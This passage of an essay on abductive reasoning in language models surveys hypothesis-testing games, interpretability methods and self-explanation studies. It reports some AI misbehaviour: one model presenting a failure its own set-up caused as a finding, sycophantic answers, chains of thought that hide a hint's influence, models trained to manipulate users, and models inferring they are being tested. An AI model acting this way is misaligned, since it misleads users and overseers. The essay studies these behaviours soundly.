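| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.14 |

The chain of thought helped these models find the rule even though they tested their guesses less severely, possibly because they made better guesses.

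Changing how models choose their tests gives better evidence that the choice matters. Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed two instructions that help people with this task. One told the model to construct a set with the opposite of a property of its last set. The other asked it to find two rules at once, one for the sets that fit and one for the sets that don't. In the six set-ups with a chain of thought, these instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%, and the models generally tried to disprove their guesses more often. Without a chain of thought, the request for two rules lowered average success from about 19% to 13%, so the instruction itself may have been too difficult for some models.

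Wason's task is famous, so a model may have read that the trick is to try an example that breaks the obvious rule. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) therefore replaces the numbers with categories of things. In one game, the player sees a bat, a seabird and a tarsier, and is likely to guess something like "vertebrates" when the answer is "animals". The player has 20 turns to propose other sets of three things or guess the category. The best of twelve models, GPT-5.2-Chat, won 75% of 100 games, and only 27% of the sets it proposed fitted its current guess. Among the models that hadn't been trained to reason at length, the best won 41% of games, and between 66% and 82% of the sets each model proposed fitted its current guess.

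Even with the new categories, the hidden category is always broader than the one the examples suggest, so a model can do well by always testing things outside its guess. It can also move from "vertebrates" to "animals" by guessing, since a wrong guess doesn't end the game. As Bertolazzi and colleagues explain, the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed in 1987 that the best test depends on how the guess relates to the truth. If the player guesses "animals" and the answer is "vertebrates", the useful test is a spider, an ant and a crab, which fit the guess but not the answer. A fairer set would include games where the answer is narrower than the likely first guess as well as games where it is broader, so that no fixed policy worked for all of them.

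Another game uses a detector that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. In the version that *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes, a model adds or removes objects, watches the detector, and then has to name the blickets and say whether any one of them is enough (a disjunctive rule) or all of them must be present (a conjunctive rule). Suppose the detector lights up with only objects A and B on it. It could be responding to A alone, to B alone, to either one, or only to both together. Leaving both objects in place reveals nothing new, but removing B shows whether A is enough, which rules out two of the four explanations.

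Someone who believes that both objects are needed to light the detector will expect the light to go off when B is removed. If it does, the belief has passed a test it could have failed. A good test is therefore one for which rival explanations predict different results, whether or not the tester expects a positive result.

People can infer rules better when they choose the trials themselves. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments, adults who only watched someone else's trials often missed conjunctive rules that preschool children readily inferred. When adults chose their own, they did well on conjunctive rules with relatively few, informative trials. A model that fails after reading a fixed record of trials might likewise do better if it could run its own.

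Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on examples of number games played under the two helpful instructions. The models then showed less confirmation bias on a blicket task and solved it more often. Stored facts about number rules can't explain this, because blickets have nothing to do with numbers. The models may have learned to look for tests that distinguish between explanations, or they may have learned a general habit of trying the opposite, which would help in both games.

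### Predicting orbits without finding the force

In all these games, the player has to explain the results they have been collecting. A deep explanation should also help answer questions of a different kind. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Newton's theory explained the ellipses and could also be used to calculate forces, which Kepler's ellipses did not describe.

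In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, would make the same advance. They trained one with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It then predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Next, they trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton, this is

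F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network received 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples and predicted the rest badly. Vafa and colleagues also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems, and had a program search for the formula that best matched its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all of them nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When a comparison model received the masses, positions and velocities directly, the same method recovered Newton's law every time.

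In a similar experiment with the board game Othello, Vafa and colleagues trained models on the moves of many games, then trained them further to reconstruct the board from the moves. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The models seem to have kept roughly what they needed to predict the next move, which was all that their original training rewarded.

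The orbit result shouldn't be treated as a general verdict on language models, because the network was small and had seen only coordinates. It couldn't read about physics or run an experiment, and nobody had asked it for an explanation. The search program would also have returned some formula even if the network's predictions were mostly noise, so the five formulas may show that the network had learned no law rather than five. But the network also did badly in a separate test that didn't involve searching for formulas. It often gave similar answers for solar systems in very different physical states, and different answers for systems in similar states.

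Part of the task may also have been unfair, because a planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same path whatever its mass, so its positions contain little information about that mass (m₂). That could explain errors about mass, but not the failure to find that the force weakens with distance, since the distance can be calculated directly from the positions.

The most important objection is that a different network did recover the law of gravity from orbits. Vafa and colleagues mention this network, which comes from a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues and had Newton's laws of motion built into its design. A network can therefore learn the law from orbits if it starts with suitable assumptions, which researchers call inductive biases. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) says it is unclear why the transformer failed, and investigates whether its inductive biases were responsible.

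Peirce regarded Kepler's work on the orbit of Mars as exemplary abduction, even though Kepler never found the law of gravity either. So a model that fails to reach Newton's law may still have inferred some other explanation. But Kepler's ellipses applied to every planet, while the formulas that Vafa and colleagues recovered changed from one sample to the next. Their experiment is good evidence that almost perfect prediction doesn't guarantee a unified explanation, but it doesn't show that training on prediction can never produce one.

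### Research without a set answer

Scientists also have to decide when an approach has failed, usually without anyone to tell them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how six models did on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of model capabilities. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

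Reusing an old explanation isn't in itself a failure of abduction, since that explanation may be right. Relying on a first attempt is more worrying when the model could have checked it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from an earlier round of tests. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented this as a key finding about what the models could do, when its own set-up had caused the problem.

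Both explanations account for the missing answers, but they predict different results if the limit is raised. Most of the missing answers should appear if the set-up is at fault, whereas the models should still fail if they can't do the task. GPT-6 Astra could have rerun the experiment with a higher limit. It did something very similar with the colour-swapping balls in Yang and colleagues' simulated room, where it chose a collision that would distinguish between two explanations. So it can design such a test, but it doesn't always do so when one is needed.

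Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of an article from Nature Portfolio, describes a longer trial by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton. They took the research questions from two papers submitted to a leading conference and gave them to a system built on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the system had six days and $3,000 worth of computing. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

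The system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck on technical errors. But it settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't backtrack when its method failed. It also reviewed its own work too leniently and kept narrowing its conclusions until they no longer meant much. Narrowing a claim can be a proper response to contrary evidence, but if every failure leads only to a smaller claim, the system never tests the original hypothesis against a different one.

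Some of the fault may lie with the software around the model, and according to Huxiu, some experts think stricter controls would solve part of the problem. The graders also knew how their own studies had turned out, which may have made them stricter. People get attached to their first ideas too, and nobody gave human researchers the same questions and six days, so these trials can't show that the models are worse than people at giving up an explanation.

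A poor result doesn't always show which step went wrong. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. A model could fall short because it never thought of a good method, or because it thought of one and gave it up too soon. To tell which happened, graders would need a record of the ideas each model tried and why it dropped them.

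### Reasons and pressure

Giving up an explanation is a sign of abductive reasoning only if the model does so for a reason. Chat models sometimes abandon a correct answer just because the user objects, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Suppose a model has inferred that Tim and Harry made up, and the user replies, "You're wrong, they still have business to settle." If the model withdraws its conclusion, it may have recognised a rival explanation or just reacted to "you're wrong". Asking the model why it changed its mind won't show which happened, because it could mention the business either way.

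The control is to vary the reason and the pressure separately. The tester starts several copies of the same conversation and sends a different message in each:

| New information | Neutral message | Message with pressure | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Please check your answer." | "You're wrong." | Keep the conclusion |
| Irrelevant | "They were both wearing blue shoes." | "You're wrong. They were both wearing blue shoes." | Keep the conclusion |
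| Relevant | "They still have business to settle." | "You're wrong. They still have business to settle." | Withdraw it |

Suppose the model withdraws its conclusion 90% of the time after the neutral message about business, 10% after the neutral message about shoes, and 60% after the message about shoes with pressure. The business message raises the withdrawal rate by 80 percentage points over the neutral shoes message, and adding pressure to the shoes message raises it by 50. This model responds to reasons, but it also withdraws its conclusion far too easily under pressure. A model that was unaffected by pressure but also failed to respond to the news about the business would be just as bad.

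Another useful test is to give the model evidence against its explanation while pressing it to keep that explanation. The user could write, "I'm sure you're right that they made up, so please don't change your answer. They do still have business to settle." A model that follows the evidence should withdraw its conclusion even though the user asked it not to.

But a user's disagreement can be evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Jonathan Adler's view that trust in what people tell us rests on abduction. The best explanation of why someone asserts something is normally that they have good grounds for believing it. If the user is Harry's sister, her saying "you're wrong" is a good reason to reconsider. The tester should therefore have the user say at the start that they know nothing about the two men beyond what they have already written.

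As a further check, the user can write "you're wrong" three times without adding anything new. The first objection may give the model some reason to reconsider, but the third adds no information, so a model that keeps its explanation twice and then abandons it is yielding to pressure.

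## What the model computes on the way to its explanation

A model that yields to pressure and a model that recognises a rival explanation can give the same reply. Varying the messages helps to tell them apart. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine what it computes between reading a message and answering it, though the numbers are hard to interpret. Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it.

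A model that outputs "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it may have used a stored direct link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin". If it took two steps, its computation should include a representation of Texas, and replacing that with a representation of California should change the answer to Sacramento. The replacement should make no difference if the model used only the direct link.

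### Finding an unspoken step and changing it

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes activation patching, a common way to find out which activations matter. Applied to this example, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as Dallas and Oakland, and save the activations.
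2. Run the Dallas prompt again, but replace some of its activations with the saved ones from the Oakland prompt.
3. Compare the answers. If the new one moves towards Sacramento, the answer depends on something in the activations that changed.

Replacing everything the model computes at the word "Dallas" would be much like changing the word itself, so the researcher has to isolate the part that stands for Texas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built a more readable approximation of the model, with 30 million "features" in place of its neurons. Each feature is active on certain kinds of text, and many correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. The researchers traced which features strengthened which others on the Dallas prompt, then tested the resulting diagram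 on the original model.

In the diagram, the Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento". But they also found a shortcut that bypassed the Texas features, so the model was both working out the answer and retrieving it.

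*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a later Anthropic study, repeated this kind of test on 50 two-step questions. One was how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing the unspoken "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across the 50 questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

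The representation of "spider" might already contain a trace of "8", in which case the swap would only have inserted a 6. To check, the researchers also swapped the numbers directly. Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model identified the animal before the number.

The experiments show that a model can use an intermediate step that it never writes down. Here the model looks up one fact and uses it to look up another, which isn't abduction because Texas doesn't explain anything about Dallas. A test of abduction needs an intermediate step that would explain the evidence.

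### An unnamed diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a medical case. A 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model had to choose one other symptom to ask her about.

The model's two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The word "preeclampsia" did not appear in the prompt, and the model had not yet written it. But features for preeclampsia were active, and the researchers traced their role:

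1. Features for the pregnancy and the symptoms activated the preeclampsia features.
2. Some features for gallbladder and bile duct disease, a rival diagnosis, became active too.
3. The preeclampsia features activated features for other signs of preeclampsia, including the two likely answers.

When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis.

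This has the same structure as the Dallas case, with an unnamed step between the prompt and the answer. But preeclampsia functions as a hypothesis here. It would explain the blood pressure, the pain and the liver enzymes, whereas Texas explains nothing. It is also uncertain, has a rival, and leads to a further observation that could support it, much as astronomers used Leverrier's hypothesis to work out where to look for a planet.

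A chain of associations could produce the same result. Medical textbooks list these symptoms under preeclampsia, along with visual disturbances. A model could go from the symptoms to their usual cause, and then to another symptom of that cause, without comparing explanations. Suppressing the diagnosis would break this chain too, and the next strongest association might well lead to decreased appetite. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the unnamed diagnosis affected the answer, but much weaker evidence about how the model arrived at it.

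The model's use of the case details is also ambiguous. Pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure. Preeclampsia doesn't explain why someone is pregnant, so the model may just have linked the two words. But preeclampsia hardly ever occurs without pregnancy, so a doctor would also give the pregnancy a lot of weight, as part of the prior.

In another of their cases, a woman has a sudden, severe headache, and the model suggests asking about a stiff neck. Features for a brain haemorrhage were active, and they helped to activate features for the symptoms of meningitis. If the model were treating the two as competing explanations, evidence for a haemorrhage should count against meningitis. Association would link them, since both cause headaches and stiff necks. But a doctor might also think of meningitis at this point, to rule it out. In a third case, the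 researchers could not tell whether the model had compared how likely a symptom was under two heart conditions.

A better test would add facts that weaken the explanation but contain the same cues. Suppose the prompt says that the pregnant woman's blood pressure had been just as high for years before her pregnancy, and that a scan shows a gallstone blocking her bile duct. These facts would account for most of her symptoms. If the preeclampsia features represent an explanation, they should become less active, because preeclampsia has less left to explain. If they respond only to cues, they should stay active or become more active, because the prompt mentions high blood pressure in a pregnant woman again.

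The case is also a favourable one, because Lindsey and colleagues chose textbook symptoms with a clear leading diagnosis, and their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other models may work differently. The same researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often picks a rhyme at the line break, before it writes the line that ends with it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested for this in open-weight models. Changing the activations at the line break redirected the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B but not in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which kept relying on the last word of the previous line.

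### Information that is present but not used

An easier way to look inside a model is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations. The researcher records activations for many prompts, labels each prompt (for instance, by whether the patient has preeclampsia), trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

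A high probe score shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied six open-weight base models. Probes could classify statements containing "not" as true or false almost perfectly, yet several of the models answered poorly when asked whether the statements were true. Further training fixed those answers. Probes also did well at identifying whether a person or an AI had written a text, but on that question further training made the models' answers worse on average.

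A model can also use the same information for one task and not for another. In *Verbalizable Representations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers could read "Spanish" off the activations in all three tasks, so a probe alone would not have shown which tasks depended on it.

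Intervening on the activations is better evidence of use, but it can mislead too. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, separate four claims that researchers often run together. Here is what each would require in the diagnosis case:

| Claim | Evidence for the preeclampsia features |
|---|---|
| Association | They are active for patients with preeclampsia and not for others |
| Control | Forcing them up or down changes which symptom the model asks about |
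| Sufficiency | Copying their normal value from this case into one about gallstones makes the model ask about vision |
| Use | Copying their normal value from the gallstone case into this one stops it asking about vision |

Che and Li tested a published feature of Gemma 2 2B that is more active for unfamiliar names. Forcing it to a very high value raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Setting it near the top of its normal range, at one token, raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. The feature could control the behaviour, but it apparently didn't contribute much to it in normal operation. A set of features for singular and plural nouns in another model did pass their tests, accounting for about 95% of the difference in which verb form the model preferred.

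The diagnosis experiment supports association and control. Lindsey and colleagues generally suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, a much bigger change than another patient's symptoms would cause. Copying the features' normal values from one patient's case to another's, as in the last two rows of the table, would be a stronger test.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes, features and even interventions can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain scan that seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. Researchers who find a "hypothesis" in a trained model should therefore run the same method on an untrained one, to check that it doesn't find a hypothesis there too.

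### Whether the written reasoning made the difference

A written chain of thought may list preeclampsia and gallstones, compare them and pick one, but it shows how the model reached its answer only if it is faithful, meaning that it states what actually affected the answer. Researchers test this by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as a user's remark that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably made the difference, and the chain of thought should mention it.

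Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported an experiment of this kind. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to twelve open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. When the hint was a user's opinion, the average was 53.9%, so in almost half of those cases the chain of thought did not show that the model was following the user.

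These percentages depend partly on what counts as mentioning a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The percentages also depend on whether one reads the chain of thought or the answer given to the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model referred to the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer. In 11.8%, the model referred to the hint in neither. Even when a model refers to the hint, it may not admit that the hint changed its answer.

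Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) reports that models asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent argument each time. The rate was as high as 13% for one production model but 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

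A model may also choose a hypothesis before it writes out a comparison. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on the activations of five small models just before they began to write their reasoning. On questions about anachronisms and acceptable behaviour, the probes predicted the final answer almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.98. On logical deduction, where writing out the steps usually helped most, the AUROCs were only 0.69 to 0.88. The models seem to have worked out more of the answer as they wrote on these questions.

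Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the models were writing. The models often switched answers, and some invented premises to support the new one. One wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In an abductive task, a model could likewise choose an explanation first, then list rival explanations and give reasons for rejecting each to suit that choice.

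But the written reasoning can affect the answer even when it didn't produce the model's first inclination. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning about anachronisms with a misleading version, every model changed its answer more than half the time. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) likewise found that inserting reasoning from a different decision changed what a model chose to do, though less often once it strongly preferred one option.

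An early choice can also result from abduction. An experienced doctor may silently compare the possibilities, recognise an illness at a glance and write down the reasons later. The early choice should therefore be judged by whether it responds to the evidence. A tester could train a probe to read the model's leading diagnosis before the chain of thought begins, and then add the earlier facts about the gallstone and the woman's blood pressure. If the reading changed from preeclampsia to gallstones, the model would have responded to the new evidence before writing anything.

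### Looking for the steps of abduction

Few researchers have looked inside models for abduction. In their 2026 survey, Salimi and colleagues list limited understanding of its internal mechanisms among the field's main gaps and call for work on what distinguishes it from other kinds of inference. The closest recent work concerns reasoning in general. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that activations differ depending on whether the model is, for example, formulating a problem or making a deduction. The difference was clearest in the middle layers, and neither word choice nor word position explained it. Researchers could look for a similar difference between proposing a hypothesis and rejecting one, but finding it would again show only that the information was present in the activations.

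An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations* comes closer to separating producing an answer from choosing one. The researchers suppressed the concepts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was most inclined to put into words, apart from those it was about to say. The model did about as well as before on multiple-choice exam questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. It did much worse at completing analogies and at answering two-step questions and trivia questions without options. Suppression impaired its mathematics much less when it wrote out the steps, presumably because it could then read what it would otherwise have had to represent internally.

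None of those tasks required the model to explain anything. ART and e-CARE, which can test either choosing or writing an explanation, would be natural additions. If the suppression ruined the model's ability to write explanations but not its ability to choose them, the model could probably pick the right explanation from a list without using the unspoken steps it needs to come up with one.

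## Explaining its own identity and behaviour

Tracing features and swapping activations takes a lot of work, and most users can't do it at all. They can only ask a model what it is or why it gave an answer. Models reply readily to such questions, and what they say can come from three sources:

- Trained self-description: the model's developer trained it to say this. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is right, but it can say so without examining anything.
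- Inference from its own outputs: the model reads what it has written so far and works out what would explain it. If its earlier replies are all in German, it may conclude that someone has set it up to speak German.
- Access to internal states: the statement depends on what the model is computing, by a route that doesn't pass through the text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this with hunger, which people notice without watching their own behaviour.

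Only inference from outputs is plainly abduction. It starts from an observation, the German replies, and ends with a hypothesis that would explain them. Trained self-description is retrieval, even when it is true. Access to internal states would be more like perception, since people usually feel hungry rather than infer hunger as the best explanation for something else.

Trained self-description can also hide what the other two sources would have produced. According to Anthropic, a model learns to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. What the model says about itself may therefore describe that character rather than the model. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) points out that a model's denial of having experiences may show only that its developers trained it to deny them.

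Inference is also easy to mistake for introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, report that a model correctly estimated its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a program selects its tokens, and they count this as a minimal example of introspection. But according to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, other researchers then found that such estimates followed the style of the text the model had just written, not the actual setting. A different model that read the same text estimated the temperature just as well. Inferring a high temperature from a wild sentence is a small piece of abduction that any reader of the sentence can do.

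### Working out its own name

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model could infer its own name from its behaviour. They used three fictitious chatbots:

- Pangolin replies in German, whatever language the user writes in.
- Albatross replies only "yes" or "no", and always picks the wrong one.
- Axolotl replies in words that begin with vowels.

For each chatbot, they wrote five questions and answers about its habit and expanded these to 300. For example, one answer tells users who want replies in German to talk to Pangolin. They checked that this material contained no samples of how any chatbot talks, then fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on it.

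They then gave the model a conversation containing replies that followed one of the three habits. The replies were presented as the model's own, but another model had written them on instruction. Finally, they asked the model what its name was and how it behaved. The conversation didn't mention any of the names, so the model had to connect the replies with descriptions it had read in training. Imran and colleagues call this out-of-context abduction. It interests them partly because a model might use it to work out that it is being tested.

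With no sample replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time. After at least one German reply, it did so at least 84% of the time, and the next most common name, Axolotl, came up less than 1% of the time. Models that had not read the descriptions couldn't identify themselves, as expected.

GPT-4o didn't manage this with the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini failed with all three. GPT-4o was even less likely to call itself Axolotl when given replies full of vowels than when given no replies. Both models were better at describing the habit than at giving the name, but describing it requires only reading the conversation.

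One success in six attempts is weak evidence, and the 49% shows that GPT-4o already chose "Pangolin" more often than any other name. The German replies may have needed to make that name only modestly more likely. A switch from "Pangolin" to "Albatross" after a series of wrong one-word answers would have been more convincing.

Name length may explain some of the failures, since "Albatross" and "Axolotl" can take more tokens to write than "Pangolin". But Imran and colleagues note that GPT-4o also described Pangolin's habit more often than the others, which name length can't explain. The habits also differ in how quickly they become surprising. A German reply to an English question is odd from the first few words. Words that begin with vowels seem improbable only after several of them, and a wrong "no" looks ordinary to anyone who hasn't checked the answer. If abduction begins with a surprise,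 as Peirce thought, Pangolin was the easiest case.

### Learning to be Axolotl

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sample replies instead of including them in the conversation. They used only Axolotl, because ordinary text already contains some words that begin with vowels, which let them increase the proportion gradually. Over seven rounds of fine-tuning, the share of words beginning with vowels rose from 30–40% to over 90%. They did this with two versions of GPT-4o, only one of which had first been trained on the descriptions of the chatbots.

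From the fourth round on, the version that had read the descriptions used significantly more words beginning with vowels than the other version. After four rounds, about half of its words began with vowels, a level the other version took seven rounds to reach. Reading the descriptions made no significant difference for GPT-4o mini.

If GPT-4o had learned faster because it had worked out that it was Axolotl, it should have used that name more as its behaviour became more like Axolotl's. Its answers about its name were less tidy:

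- After one round, it called itself Pangolin more often than before, although nothing in the training was in German.
- "Axolotl" became more common until the second round, and was the most common of the three names from the third round on.
- It then became less common, apart from a jump after the fifth round. From the sixth round on, it was rarer than before the rounds began.

So the model called itself Axolotl less often just as it began to behave much more like Axolotl. Imran and colleagues say it is unclear whether this counts against out-of-context abduction. Fine-tuning on new text can make a model forget what it learned earlier, so GPT-4o might have inferred the name, used it to learn the habit, and then forgotten the name.

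The descriptions could also have helped without any inference about identity. A model that has read hundreds of sentences about replying in words that begin with vowels may learn that habit more easily. Researchers could test this by giving another copy of the model descriptions that present the same habit as a party game and don't mention a chatbot. If that copy learned just as fast, inferring its identity would have contributed nothing. The answers in the descriptions were also all of similar length and made the model's later replies shorter. Imran and colleagues don't know how this affected the results.

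### Two routes from German to Pangolin

Imran and colleagues propose two mechanisms that could explain how GPT-4o got from the German replies to the right name.

In latent multi-hop reasoning, the model takes two steps without writing them down. It infers the habit that would explain the replies, which is abduction, and then deduces the name from the fact that Pangolin has this habit. Training on the descriptions would help with the abduction as well, by making a few habits more prominent, which shortens the list of hypotheses.

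In associative activation, training has given each name and the description of its habit similar internal representations. If φ(c) represents a chatbot's name and φ(d) a description of its habit, then

‖φ(c) − φ(d)‖ < ε,

which means that the distance between them is less than some small number ε. The German replies activate the description, and the activity spreads to the name because it is so close. This is a learned link between a cue and what usually goes with it. Both mechanisms require the model to connect German text with the idea of replying in German, which it would have learned to do in pre-training.

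Imran and colleagues suggest two questions that a model should be able to answer by multi-hop reasoning but not by associative activation: "which chatbot would not have generated these responses?" and "are you named after an amphibian species?" The correct answer to the second is yes for Axolotl but no for Pangolin, which is named after a mammal.

The question about amphibians seems the weaker test, because a model could follow associations from German to Pangolin and from Pangolin to mammals, just as it could from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Asking which chatbot would *not* have written the replies is a better test, because the strongest association leads to the wrong answer. But a model might have learned to respond to "not" by picking any of the other names.

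A tester can also separate the mechanisms by giving the model a different explanation for the German. Suppose the conversation starts with the user writing, "Please answer in German, because I have an exam tomorrow." Any chatbot that follows requests would then reply in German, so the replies are little evidence of being Pangolin, and a model that reasons abductively should go back to using that name about 49% of the time. A model that relies on association should call itself Pangolin at least as often as before, since the prompt now contains the word "German" as well as German text. If the user instead asked for French and the replies still came in German, being Pangolin would be a very good explanation.

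In this experiment, it makes no difference that the model is reasoning about itself. It didn't write the replies, and it would face much the same problem if asked which chatbot wrote them.

### How people explain themselves

People also seem to infer things about themselves as an outside observer would. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the processes that lead to their judgements. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Nisbett and Wilson thought people may instead explain a decision using its context and general beliefs about how such decisions are made. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes these explanations as confabulation, neuropsychologists' term for the false explanations that patients with brain lesions sincerely give for their actions.

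In a later series of experiments, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. Many didn't notice and explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts a similar finding in patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated. The hemisphere that controls speech will explain an action that the other one started, without having access to the real cause.

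These explanations are wrong, but many of them look like abduction. Someone handed a photograph they think they chose looks for a reason they would have chosen it, such as a nice smile. They never consider the true explanation, that the experimenter swapped the photographs. So when a model explains its own behaviour falsely, this doesn't show that it only retrieved the explanation.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* adds that people may be able to report information that went into a decision without having access to the process that used it. For example, a juror might correctly remember hearing about the defendant's debts but be wrong about how much they affected her decision.

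*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) collected explanations from six leading models that had misjudged writers' ages and then learned the real ones. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical. They mentioned stereotypes in 68 of 114 sessions, such as having taken enthusiasm for sport as a sign of a teenage writer. DeepSeek V4 was also the model most affected by this bias. The study concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the models reached their judgements.

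That may be true, but the finding is weak evidence for it. A model that relies heavily on stereotypes could correctly give them as the cause of its mistake either by rereading its answer or by repeating a familiar apology for this kind of mistake. A better test would include mistakes with other causes, such as a misleading date in the text. If the model also attributed those to stereotypes, it would be reciting a stock explanation.

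### Describing habits learned in training

A model can sometimes describe its behaviour without having any of it to read. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in a certain way, without ever training them to talk about it, and then asked them about themselves. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open-weight models:

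- One model learned to choose risky gambles over safe rewards. When asked about its attitude to risk, it described itself correctly every time.
- Another learned to write insecure code, and acknowledged this in 85% of its answers.
- A third learned to manipulate users into saying a particular word without saying it itself. Depending on the word, 56% or 66% of its answers about its aim were correct.

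Imran and colleagues classify such results as inductive, because the model generalises from many examples of one habit. But the model may not have examined its behaviour. Bozoukov and colleagues produced the same self-descriptions by adding a fixed list of numbers (a steering vector) to the original model's activations. The vectors for risky choices and for insecure code were almost unrelated, so the models don't seem to have a general ability to observe themselves.

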